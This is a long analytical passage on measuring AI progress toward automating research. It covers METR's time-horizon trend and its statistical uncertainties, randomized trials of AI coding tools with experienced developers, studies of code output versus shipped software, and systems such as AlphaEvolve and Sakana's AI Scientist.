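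doubling time = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g.

The doubling time is 3.6 months if growth is tenfold a year and 7.6 months if it is threefold. The revised suite was not an independent check on the original, because the two share 155 tasks and some runs, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes.

Opus 4.6, measured weeks later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra reported on Planned Obsolescence that the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

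The November update by Kinniment and colleagues uses new, harder tasks that a program can still check. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, the same pace as the January figure of tenfold growth a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* had predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of companies' spending on computation and could no longer grow much faster than the total. This slowdown has not occurred as of November 2026.

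### Carrying the trend forward

If a horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/D) in m months. Starting from one hour in March 2025, a seven-month doubling gives 2^(20/7), or about 7 hours, by November 2026. The measured figure is up to 27 hours, nearly four times what the old trend gives.

The comparison is rough because the one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks. If the new tasks suit AI models better than the old ones did, some of the increase comes from the change in tasks. The table's figures rise from 50 minutes to 27 hours in 20 months, which is one doubling every four months. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is a little shorter.

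A working month is about 167 hours, so going from a 27-hour horizon to a one-month horizon takes log₂(167 ÷ 27), or about 2.6, doublings. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the best models would reach one month after nine and a half months, in about September 2027. If it doubles every seven months, they would reach it in mid-2028. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated to a date between late 2028 and early 2031, which is later than both of these dates.

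These dates are for a 50% chance of success. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were about five times shorter, so reaching the same task length at 80% takes another 2.3 doublings. If that gap holds, AI would reach an 80% horizon of one month in about May 2028 at the faster pace and October 2029 at the slower one.

Past measurements do not show which curve to extend. Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable curves to the results from the revised suite. They matched the past equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR answers that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It also sees no basis for a curve that levels off, because growth has not yet slowed.

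One reason to expect the doubling time to shorten eventually is that an AI that could do anything a person can would complete tasks of any length. Its time horizon would be infinite, which steady doubling never reaches. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the 2025 paper, considers this a good argument in METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), but notes that there is very little data on when or how sharply the doubling time would shorten. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, changing the one number that governs this effect moves the predicted arrival of the first fully automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

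### Too few long tasks, and uncertain human times

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model mostly fails, and it is running out of them. The revised suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none above 30 hours. METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from its tasks and refitting the curve. When a sample leaves out several of the hardest tasks, the model's success rate hardly falls as tasks get longer, so the fitted curve crosses 50% far beyond the longest task. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 extended to 66 hours. The interval for Opus 4.5 was also wide, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

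A few tasks can change the measured time horizon substantially. The problems and solutions for about 15% of the suite are public, including five of the RE-Bench environments. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculates Opus 4.6's horizon without any public tasks, which reduces it from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference comes from RE-Bench. Opus 4.5 had never passed the task of training GPT-2 to answer questions and had passed the task of repairing a damaged embedding half the time, while Opus 4.6 passed both every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and the scores seem genuine. METR thinks the model is simply very good at optimisation. Still, it would have been reasonable to exclude the public tasks from the start, which would have made the headline figure about seven hours.

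The estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter everywhere. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered data described a strictly better model. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR also found a mistake in its fitting procedure, and correcting it in March 2026 lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

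All of these results depend on how long the tasks take humans, and those times are uncertain. Experts estimated the times for 29% of the tasks in the revised suite. The share is much higher for long tasks, where *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* counts only five measured times among the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When METR compared its estimates with measured times, four-fifths of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, and four-fifths of single human attempts were within a factor of three.

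Errors of this size probably inflate the horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks listed as longest are disproportionately those whose length someone has overestimated. METR's best guess is that a correction would lower these horizons by about 30%, though it cannot rule out anything from 0% to 60%. In a cruder test, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as if it took exactly eight. Recent horizons fell by only 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so the long horizons are not due to a few greatly overestimated tasks.

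By contrast, leaving out failed human attempts lowers the measured horizons. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than six hours, but METR's average excludes that person. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis in November with the failures included, and horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Kwa had acknowledged the direction of this effect in January. He explained that METR left the failures out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's length.

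ErnestScribbler also tested what would happen if the human times were all too long or all too short, by as much as one skilled person typically differs from another. Horizons moved by a factor of 2.3 up or down, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

If every estimate of how long a task takes a human is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, but the doubling time stays the same. The effect on forecasts is modest. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which moves the date of a one-month horizon by about four months at the current pace, or eight at the old one. The horizons are too imprecise to quote to the minute, but that is not a good reason to dismiss the trend.

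An error that grows with the length of the task would matter more because it would distort the apparent acceleration, a point Kwa credits to his colleague Tom Cunningham. If METR has the short tasks right but believes its longest tasks take three times as long as they really do, the 27 hours would become 9. The horizon would then have doubled every 5.8 months since March 2025 instead of every four, and most of the speedup over the old trend would disappear. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger people, and asked METR for the data. If METR did, the long tasks would take an average professional longer than its times indicate, and the real trend would be faster.

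Timing more people on the tasks would settle much of this, but it would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. According to Newsroom America's account of the November update, METR "estimated" that its longest new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, so the weakness probably remains at the task lengths most relevant to the newest models.

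### Whether every tenfold increase is equally large

METR's chart plots task length on a logarithmic scale, so going from 3 minutes to 30 looks like the same achievement as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This is right only if each tenfold increase in length makes tasks harder for AI by the same amount, which is an assumption built into METR's formula.

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, used the results of all 26 models to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks is for AI. They assumed nothing about how difficulty relates to the time a task takes a person, except that longer tasks never become easier on average. The relation was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks therefore adds much less difficulty for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks,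 even though both are tenfold increases in length.

Their version also predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's approach did, on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the improvement was for models of about GPT-4's generation, whose horizons fall inside the flat band. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the criticism applies mainly to the middle of the series and leaves the recent horizons almost unchanged. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential.

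Nguyen and Fithian's method gives each model an ability score, based on which tasks it passes, before any conversion into human time. Oddly, after rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons do. METR's line may therefore be a good measure of how able the models are at this kind of task, even if hours are a convenient but slightly inaccurate unit for it.

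That would partly answer Gregory Lewis (2026), who argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another. A small increase in score could mean an enormous gain in usefulness or a trivial one. People at least understand hours of human work as a unit. But Nguyen and Fithian's flat band shows that even hours can mislead, and nobody knows how difficulty changes for tasks longer than a day, where the curve might flatten again or become steeper.

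How soon AI can complete month-long tasks may depend on what makes those tasks long. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. Its example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand. If month-long software projects can mostly be split into day-long pieces, models that can do a day's work may soon be able to do a month's. The next 2.6 doublings could be harder than the last ones if the difficulty lies in keeping the whole project in view.

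### Test tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks, like those of the other benchmarks, are tidier than most paid work. Kwa and colleagues therefore rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as limited resources or a situation that changes while the agent is acting. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both and showed no sign of levelling off on the messier half.

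How long a task takes also depends heavily on how well the person knows the project. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix problems in METR's own software, the contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as its maintainers. METR's human times come from similar newcomers. If the same ratios applied elsewhere, 27 hours of a newcomer's work would take someone who knew the project well between 1.5 and 5.5 hours. METR therefore tells readers to interpret a horizon as the time a new employee or freelancer would need, rather than an experienced member of staff.

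Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR's follow-up research found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, which was how Alex worked in Cotra's story. Horizons in the other areas also grew exponentially, which METR takes as support for the trend. In a reply to readers at Transformer, Witkin objected that this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the other benchmarks share METR's faults: many of the times given for humans are guesses, the tasks are unrealistic, and AI companies train hard for all of them.

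Kwa partly concedes the point about training, since any task that a program can score can also become training material. A fair test therefore needs tasks more realistic than the ones the companies train on. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics and warned that it might not extend to other work.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a more direct comparison, using figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how well AI does their own staff's work. Naam estimated horizons on METR's scale from a general index of benchmark scores. At 80% success, his estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's for the same models. For the best models available in September, his estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's horizon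 was about 12 minutes.

Some of that gap comes from Naam's estimate. METR's measurements in November reached 27 hours at 50% success. Horizons at 80% success have been five to ten times shorter, which would be around three to five hours. That is 13 to 27 times as long as 12 minutes, which is still a very large gap. Some of the companies' internal tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam himself discusses.

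The gap's effect on the timing of research automation depends on whether the gap is growing. If it stayed constant at 13 to 27 times, real work would follow the same path as METR's chart with a delay of about four or five doublings, or 13 to 17 months at the current pace. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The 2025 comparison of messy and tidy tasks suggests a constant gap, but it predates most of the recent acceleration. Naam's evidence is newer and comes from real work, but it covers only four months at one company. Another year of the same data would be more useful than further argument about METR's tasks.

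### Why a month-long horizon is not automated research

If the trend holds, agents in 2027 or 2028 will complete about half of the well-specified software tasks that take a skilled newcomer a month. Much of AI research is well-specified software work once someone has decided what to build. A month is enough to write a new training system or to reproduce a paper and extend its experiments. Agents would reach this level at the start of the period in which Cotra set her story, and well before her median of 2040.

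Companies could not hand AI every task shorter than the horizon, though. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly and hard to detect. METR cannot measure horizons at that level. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, and almost none could be faulty, because if 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score below 99%.

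Doubling the length of task that an AI agent can complete does not necessarily halve the human work that remains. Suppose a researcher steps in ten times during a project and spends 10 minutes each time correcting the agent. A better agent might need help only five times, but with subtler problems that take 20 minutes each to understand. The researcher would still spend 100 minutes helping, and would save time only if the agent worked faster between interventions.

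The longest projects also involve other people. Alex writes to colleagues and joins calls, but as of January 2026 none of the tasks behind METR's chart included a back-and-forth with a person. Kwa asks what a three-year horizon would mean. It could describe an AI that does a three-year project with a manager's usual guidance, or one that needs no guidance, and METR's tasks cannot distinguish between the two. The second AI would be close to automating research, while the first would still need someone to choose the direction and recognise a bad result. Models are still weaker at that kind of judgement.

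Kwa writes that converting a time horizon into a research speedup requires measuring how long people spend instructing the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves. The speedup could be much smaller than one would expect from the horizon, because an agent that does two hours' work in ten minutes saves very little time if its user needs most of two hours to check the result.

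## The 2025 randomized trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers

In early 2025, when the best models had time horizons of about an hour, METR timed experienced developers doing real work with and without AI, partly to learn when AI might begin to speed up AI R&D. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. Most experts had expected a speedup on real projects similar to that in earlier experiments, in which programmers finished small, artificial tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI.

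### How the trial worked

The 16 developers contributed regularly to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up any that would take more than about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random, usually with a simulated coin flip, whether the developer could use AI for that task.

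Earlier field studies measured output by counting lines of code or submitted changes. AI can raise both counts without more work getting done, because it may write longer code or encourage people to divide a task into smaller pieces. In METR's trial, the developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it.

When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a chat window and agent, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best coding models of the time. METR gave them basic training in Cursor and paid them $150 an hour. They finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without it, and reported how long each task took, including any changes a reviewer asked for.

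Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with this equation:

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε.

T is the time the task took, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time needed without AI, and ε is random variation. The percentage change in time due to AI is exp(β) − 1. Including the forecast adjusts for differences in task difficulty. By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes, compared with 106 minutes for the rest. A plain comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, and adjusting for difficulty reduces it to 19%.

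METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the increase in completion time with AI. A job that takes 100 minutes without AI would take about 119 minutes with it, but the data are compatible with 102 to 139 minutes. The trial is good evidence that AI was not saving these developers much time, but it is less informative about how much AI slowed them.

### What developers believed about their own speed

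The developers forecast before starting that AI would cut their time by 24%, and estimated afterward that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting a 39% reduction on average and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

The developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%, which would have made them 1.25 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.80). They actually took 19% more time, which made them about 0.84 times as fast (1 ÷ 1.19). They therefore overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5, even though they had just done the work.

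The developers were wrong about AI's average effect but could roughly rank tasks by how much it would help. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had forecast that it would save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank.

METR is more confident in this gap between belief and measurement than in the slowdown itself. The confidence interval for the slowdown extends down to a 2% increase in task time, which is close to zero but still far from the 20% reduction developers thought they had experienced. METR also expects the gap to appear in more settings than the slowdown. The gap is a good reason to check self-reported speedups, including those from Anthropic's staff, against other evidence. It doesn't justify dividing every such report by 1.5, since other people using other tools may misjudge by more or less.

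### Why AI slowed them down

Developers could have ignored AI whenever it failed to help, so weak tools alone cannot explain the result. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, using interviews, surveys, comparisons between groups of tasks and 143 hours of screen recordings labelled by activity. They judged that five probably contributed to the slowdown, six were unlikely to have contributed and the evidence on the other ten was unclear. Many of the comparisons involve few tasks, and the researchers warn against relying heavily on any one comparison.

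The developers' optimism is one of the five factors because it explains why they kept using tools that slowed them down. Another is their expertise, since the slowdown was larger on tasks that resembled their earlier work and on tasks they could complete without looking things up. AI helped more with unfamiliar work. One developer who had never used Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at certain points when someone saves or shares code, thought a task involving them would have taken three hours longer without AI.

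The projects were also difficult for AI because they were large and complex, and much of what a contributor needed to know was not written down. One developer compared AI to a new contributor who doesn't know the right place to make a change. Another said a model could not infer that a particular line had to stay for the program to keep working with older data.

The fifth explanation is that the AI's output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and three-quarters said they read every line the AI wrote. In recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. One developer "wasted at least an hour" trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the code away and solved it by hand.

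Another participant maintained a project that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. Finding out why some tests ran slowly was supposed to take half an hour, and writing a batch of new tests an hour. With AI, each took more than four hours. The agent didn't follow conventions that were plain from neighbouring files, so the maintainer had to keep correcting it and rewriting the instructions. It would then produce three or four good tests in a row before going wrong again and needing a fresh start. Some tasks without AI overran too, so these two cases alone don't show that AI caused the delays. The maintainer found getting the agent to do repetitive work more fun than doing it by hand, which may partly explain why slower work felt faster.

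Quentin Anthony, who also took part, recommends strictly limiting the time spent with a model, according to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025). Such a limit would have prevented some of the largest losses of time.

Becker and colleagues found no sign that developers improved over their first 50 hours of using Cursor, though many readers suspected that inexperience explained the slowdown, since only 44% had used the tool before. The one developer who had reported more than 50 hours of experience was roughly 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial, and AI had slowed this person down. Counting both, the effect for experienced users is about zero. Two people are too few to settle whether much more practice would have helped.

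It is also unclear whether AI led developers to do more than each task required. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when AI was allowed, though this difference could be due to chance. Yet developers who said AI had made their tasks grow were slowed down less than the others. Some developers said they used AI too much because they were in an experiment, and people who depended on AI may have declined to join. Becker and colleagues could not settle these points, nor could they determine the effects of task order, small task size, waiting time, extra corrections after review, the ease of working with AI, or letting models do more computation to get better results.

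The researchers found evidence against the remaining six explanations for the slowdown. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were 24% slower with it, so an unfamiliar editor was not the cause. Developers broke the rule against using AI in only three of 54 recordings of tasks meant to be done without it. Among developers who finished everything they had agreed to do, the slowdown was 21%. Timing the recordings instead of using self-reported times made almost no difference, and other statistical methods gave similar results. Most developers had used leading models of the day.

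### How AI could pass hour-long tests and still cost experts time

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, yet in the trial it slowed down developers whose tasks took about two hours. These results seem to conflict, and METR investigated by giving the model some of the same tasks to attempt alone.

METR (2025) had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects. The maintainers had completed these tasks in 1.3 hours on average. The agent worked without seeing the maintainers' tests, and its code passed all of them 38% of the time. The model's 50-minute time horizon, combined with the slope calculated earlier for GPT-5, implies a similar success rate of about 41% on a 78-minute task.

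METR then read 15 of the agent's submissions closely and found that none was good enough to add to the project without changes. Four had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three broke the project's formatting or similar rules. The maintainers cared about all of these problems, but the automatic score did not measure them. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

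A rough calculation shows how such an agent could slow someone down. Suppose a developer asks it to try a task first. If the code works, the developer repairs it, and if not, they start again by hand. The expected time is

r + p·f + (1 − p)·T,

where T is the time needed without AI, p is the chance that the agent's code works, f is the time needed to repair working code, and r is the time spent writing instructions, waiting and reading the result. With T = 78 minutes, p = 0.38 and f = 26 minutes, this comes to about r + 58. The developer breaks even if r is 20 minutes. If r is 35 minutes, the task takes 93 minutes, which is 19% longer than doing it by hand.

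The calculation leaves out any useful work the developer could salvage from a failed attempt, and in the trial developers mostly worked alongside the AI instead of handing over whole tasks. METR's repair times are also rough guesses by people who could compare the agent's code with the finished human version. Still, the numbers are realistic enough to show that an agent can do well on a benchmark and still slow its user down.

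METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a larger study, found the same gap between tests and human standards. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without knowing their source. About half of the changes that passed the SWE-bench tests would not have been accepted, even after adjusting for the maintainers' own inconsistency. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had actually merged. METR does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on the models' ability because the models, unlike human developers, had no chance to respond to criticism. METR says the result makes the 2025 slowdown slightly less surprising.

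The maintainers' knowledge of their projects helped them work quickly and meet standards that the tests didn't cover. This contributed to the slowdown because AI had little to add to their speed and often fell short of those standards. METR measures time horizons by how long tasks take newcomers. If newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the 18 tasks, as they had on METR's own software, the average task would have taken them at least six hours, and a model with a 50-minute horizon should rarely have succeeded. The model passed the tests 38% of the time, so the tasks were probably easier than that for an outsider who only had to write working code.

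### The follow-up and the developers who refused to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. By then, agents that can carry out a whole task from a written request, such as Claude Code, had become common.

| Trial and group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Speed compared with no AI |
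|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer | 0.84 times |
| From August 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 times |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 times |

METR reports the last two results as "−18%" and "−4%", where the minus sign means that tasks took less time. The notation is easy to misread, especially because METR also writes of "a speedup of −18%". *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review article, describes the result for the returning developers as "essentially unchanged", apparently because −18% was misread as another slowdown.

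Both new intervals include zero, so neither result clearly shows a gain. The bigger problem is selection, both of developers and of tasks. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, so the trial lost some of its keenest AI users. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

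Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the other five. Using AI for all ten saves two and a half hours, or 25%. If the developer submits only the five tasks where AI makes no difference, the trial will measure no time savings.

METR infers from the missing developers and tasks that the true saving was probably larger than it measured. This inference requires only that developers rank tasks roughly correctly by how much time AI will save. They did so in the first trial, although they expected far too large a saving overall. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis of the new data, again found their ranking informative. AI reduced the time by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. TFD chose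 the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference, so the difference may be overstated.

TFD found that AI reduced task time by 6% across the whole sample. It then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing, and that AI would have helped them about as much as it helped the most favourable cases in the data. Under those assumptions, it estimated a saving of roughly 20%, which would make developers 1.25 times as fast. This estimate is an illustration, not an upper limit, because AI may have helped the missing developers more than it helped anyone who stayed.

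The new data had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some people for reasons unrelated to AI. Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI. Others ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks AI probably saved developers more time in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. Measuring the effect will get harder as AI improves, because people will be less willing to work without it.

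### More code, but a smaller rise in finished software

Researchers can count what developers produce without asking anyone to give up AI, and they can use records of past work from far more people than a trial can recruit. The disadvantage is that output can grow more than useful work does, a problem METR had tried to avoid.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief in June 2025 set a target of doubling output with AI within a year. The measure was pull requests, or sets of code changes submitted for review. The average number per developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

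AI may not have caused all of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for trends that affected everyone by comparing with developers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across the whole company at once in early 2026, and could have come from better models or something else. Because the developers chose when and how much to use AI, even the factor of 1.5 is less reliable than a result from a randomized trial. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adopting AI at only 14% and 18%, though He and colleagues think these methods miss gains that grow with use.

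The results by project age fit METR's trial. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The developers in METR's trial worked on projects that were about ten years old on average.

The extra code also needed checking. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by automated tools rose to about 84%. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality but doesn't rule out slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

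Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied whether developers who write more code with AI tools also release more software. Using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code, they matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similar person from a year earlier. Tools that complete a line as the developer types raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But the number of projects people worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of software releases by 30%. In four large app stores, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no rise in the total use of new apps.

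They explain the pattern by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their model, AI output and human effort are strong complements, meaning that more of one is worth little without more of the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all. If the two inputs have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, the output of one stage is

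Y = (½·X⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X is the amount of code arriving from the stage before and H is human effort. Both start at 1, so Y starts at 1 too. Doubling the code raises Y to about 1.21. Unlimited code raises it only to 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, unless people also do more or AI takes over their part.

The two studies and the trial measure different things, so their results can differ and all be correct. A company can produce twice as many pull requests while an expert working on an old project saves little time on a given task. For AI R&D, the number of finished, useful experiments would be a better measure than pull requests or time saved, but none of the three studies counted them.

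### Why the trial cannot date the automation of research

The trial is strong evidence that AI coding tools were not yet making every kind of skilled programmer much faster in early 2025. The developers thought the tools had sped them up when the tools had actually slowed them down, so estimates of how much AI was speeding up research at the time should rest on measured results rather than researchers' impressions.

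The trial's setting limits how far its result applies to AI research. Some AI research resembles the work in the trial, because companies have large, long-lived training systems that a few engineers know very well. But much AI research consists of writing short programs to test one idea, and a researcher may not care about their documentation or formatting. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects. So AI could have slowed the engineers who maintained a company's training system while speeding up the researchers who used it.

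The trial also measured how much AI helps people, which need not improve at the same pace as AI's ability to do AI R&D without them. In the calculation above, the developer took 93 minutes with AI instead of 78, a 19% slowdown, because the agent's code was usable only 38% of the time and then took 26 minutes to repair. If a better agent's code is usable 90% of the time and takes ten minutes to repair, the expected time falls to about 52 minutes, roughly a third less than without AI, even if the developer still spends 35 minutes on instructions, waiting and reading. If the code becomes reliable enough to use without reading it, most of those 35 minutes disappear too.

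Measured productivity can stay flat or even fall while models improve, then rise quickly once people no longer have to check and redo so much of the work. A slowdown in early 2025 is compatible with automated research in the late 2020s, when Cotra set her story, and also with her 2022 median of about 2040. In the trial, the developers still chose the tasks, knew what a good result looked like and decided when the work was finished. An AI that automates research would have to do all of that itself, so which timeline is more likely depends on how quickly AI becomes reliable at those tasks.

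## AI systems attempting whole research projects

Several systems built since 2024 make some of the decisions that developers made themselves in METR's trial, such as what to work on and whether a result is good. These systems get their best results on problems where a program can score each attempt.

### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs by trial and selection. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluation function, which runs the program and returns a score, such as the program's running time. AlphaEvolve picks a few earlier versions from a database, shows them and their scores to one of Google's Gemini models, and asks for an edit. It then runs the edited program, stores the score and repeats the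 process. The database keeps some unusual versions as well as the top scorers, so the search is less likely to settle early on one idea.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 grids of numbers with 48 separate multiplications, which also works for complex numbers. The standard method takes 4³ = 64. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice handles the 4×4 case with 7² = 49. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time.

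Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computers. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average. Another run sped up a piece of low-level code used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The two figures show how small a part of the training AlphaEvolve had touched. If the code took a share s of the training time and then ran 1.23 times as fast, the saving is

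s × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01,

so s is about 5%.

Gemini had thus helped train its successors faster, the kind of feedback that Cotra's scenario depends on. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and noted that the loop from one version to the next took months. People had also noticed that this code was worth speeding up and written a test that measured the right thing. AlphaEvolve can't start without such a test, and Novikov and colleagues call this its main limitation.

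### The AI Scientist

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built a system that has to choose its own research questions. Lu, Lu and colleagues described the first version in *The AI Scientist* (2024). It proposed ideas, edited starter code that people had written, ran the experiments, and wrote up the results, for about $15 per paper. When Beel, Kan and Baumgart tested it independently in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), 42% of its experiments failed because of coding errors, and it labelled well-known ideas as new.

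*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) presents a second version that works without the starting code. It searches the literature to check its ideas, then explores experiments as a branching tree in which each branch is a script with its results. The system tries to repair scripts that crash, and a language model picks the most promising working scripts to extend. The search starts with a first working version, then moves to tuning, the main experiments, and tests of which components matter. A model that can read images criticises the graphs before the paper is finished.

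Sakana submitted three of these papers to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, with the organisers' agreement. The workshop was devoted to ideas that fail, and its reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it before publication as planned. The paper reported that an extra penalty during training, meant to help a network combine familiar parts in new ways, had not helped.

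This was the first well-documented case of a fully AI-written paper passing such a review, but workshops at these conferences are easier to get into than the main programme. They accept around 60% to 70% of submissions, compared with 20% to 30% for the main programme. One of Sakana's three papers was accepted, which is below the usual workshop rate even though its staff had picked the three from a larger batch. The staff's own review found citation mistakes and concluded that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

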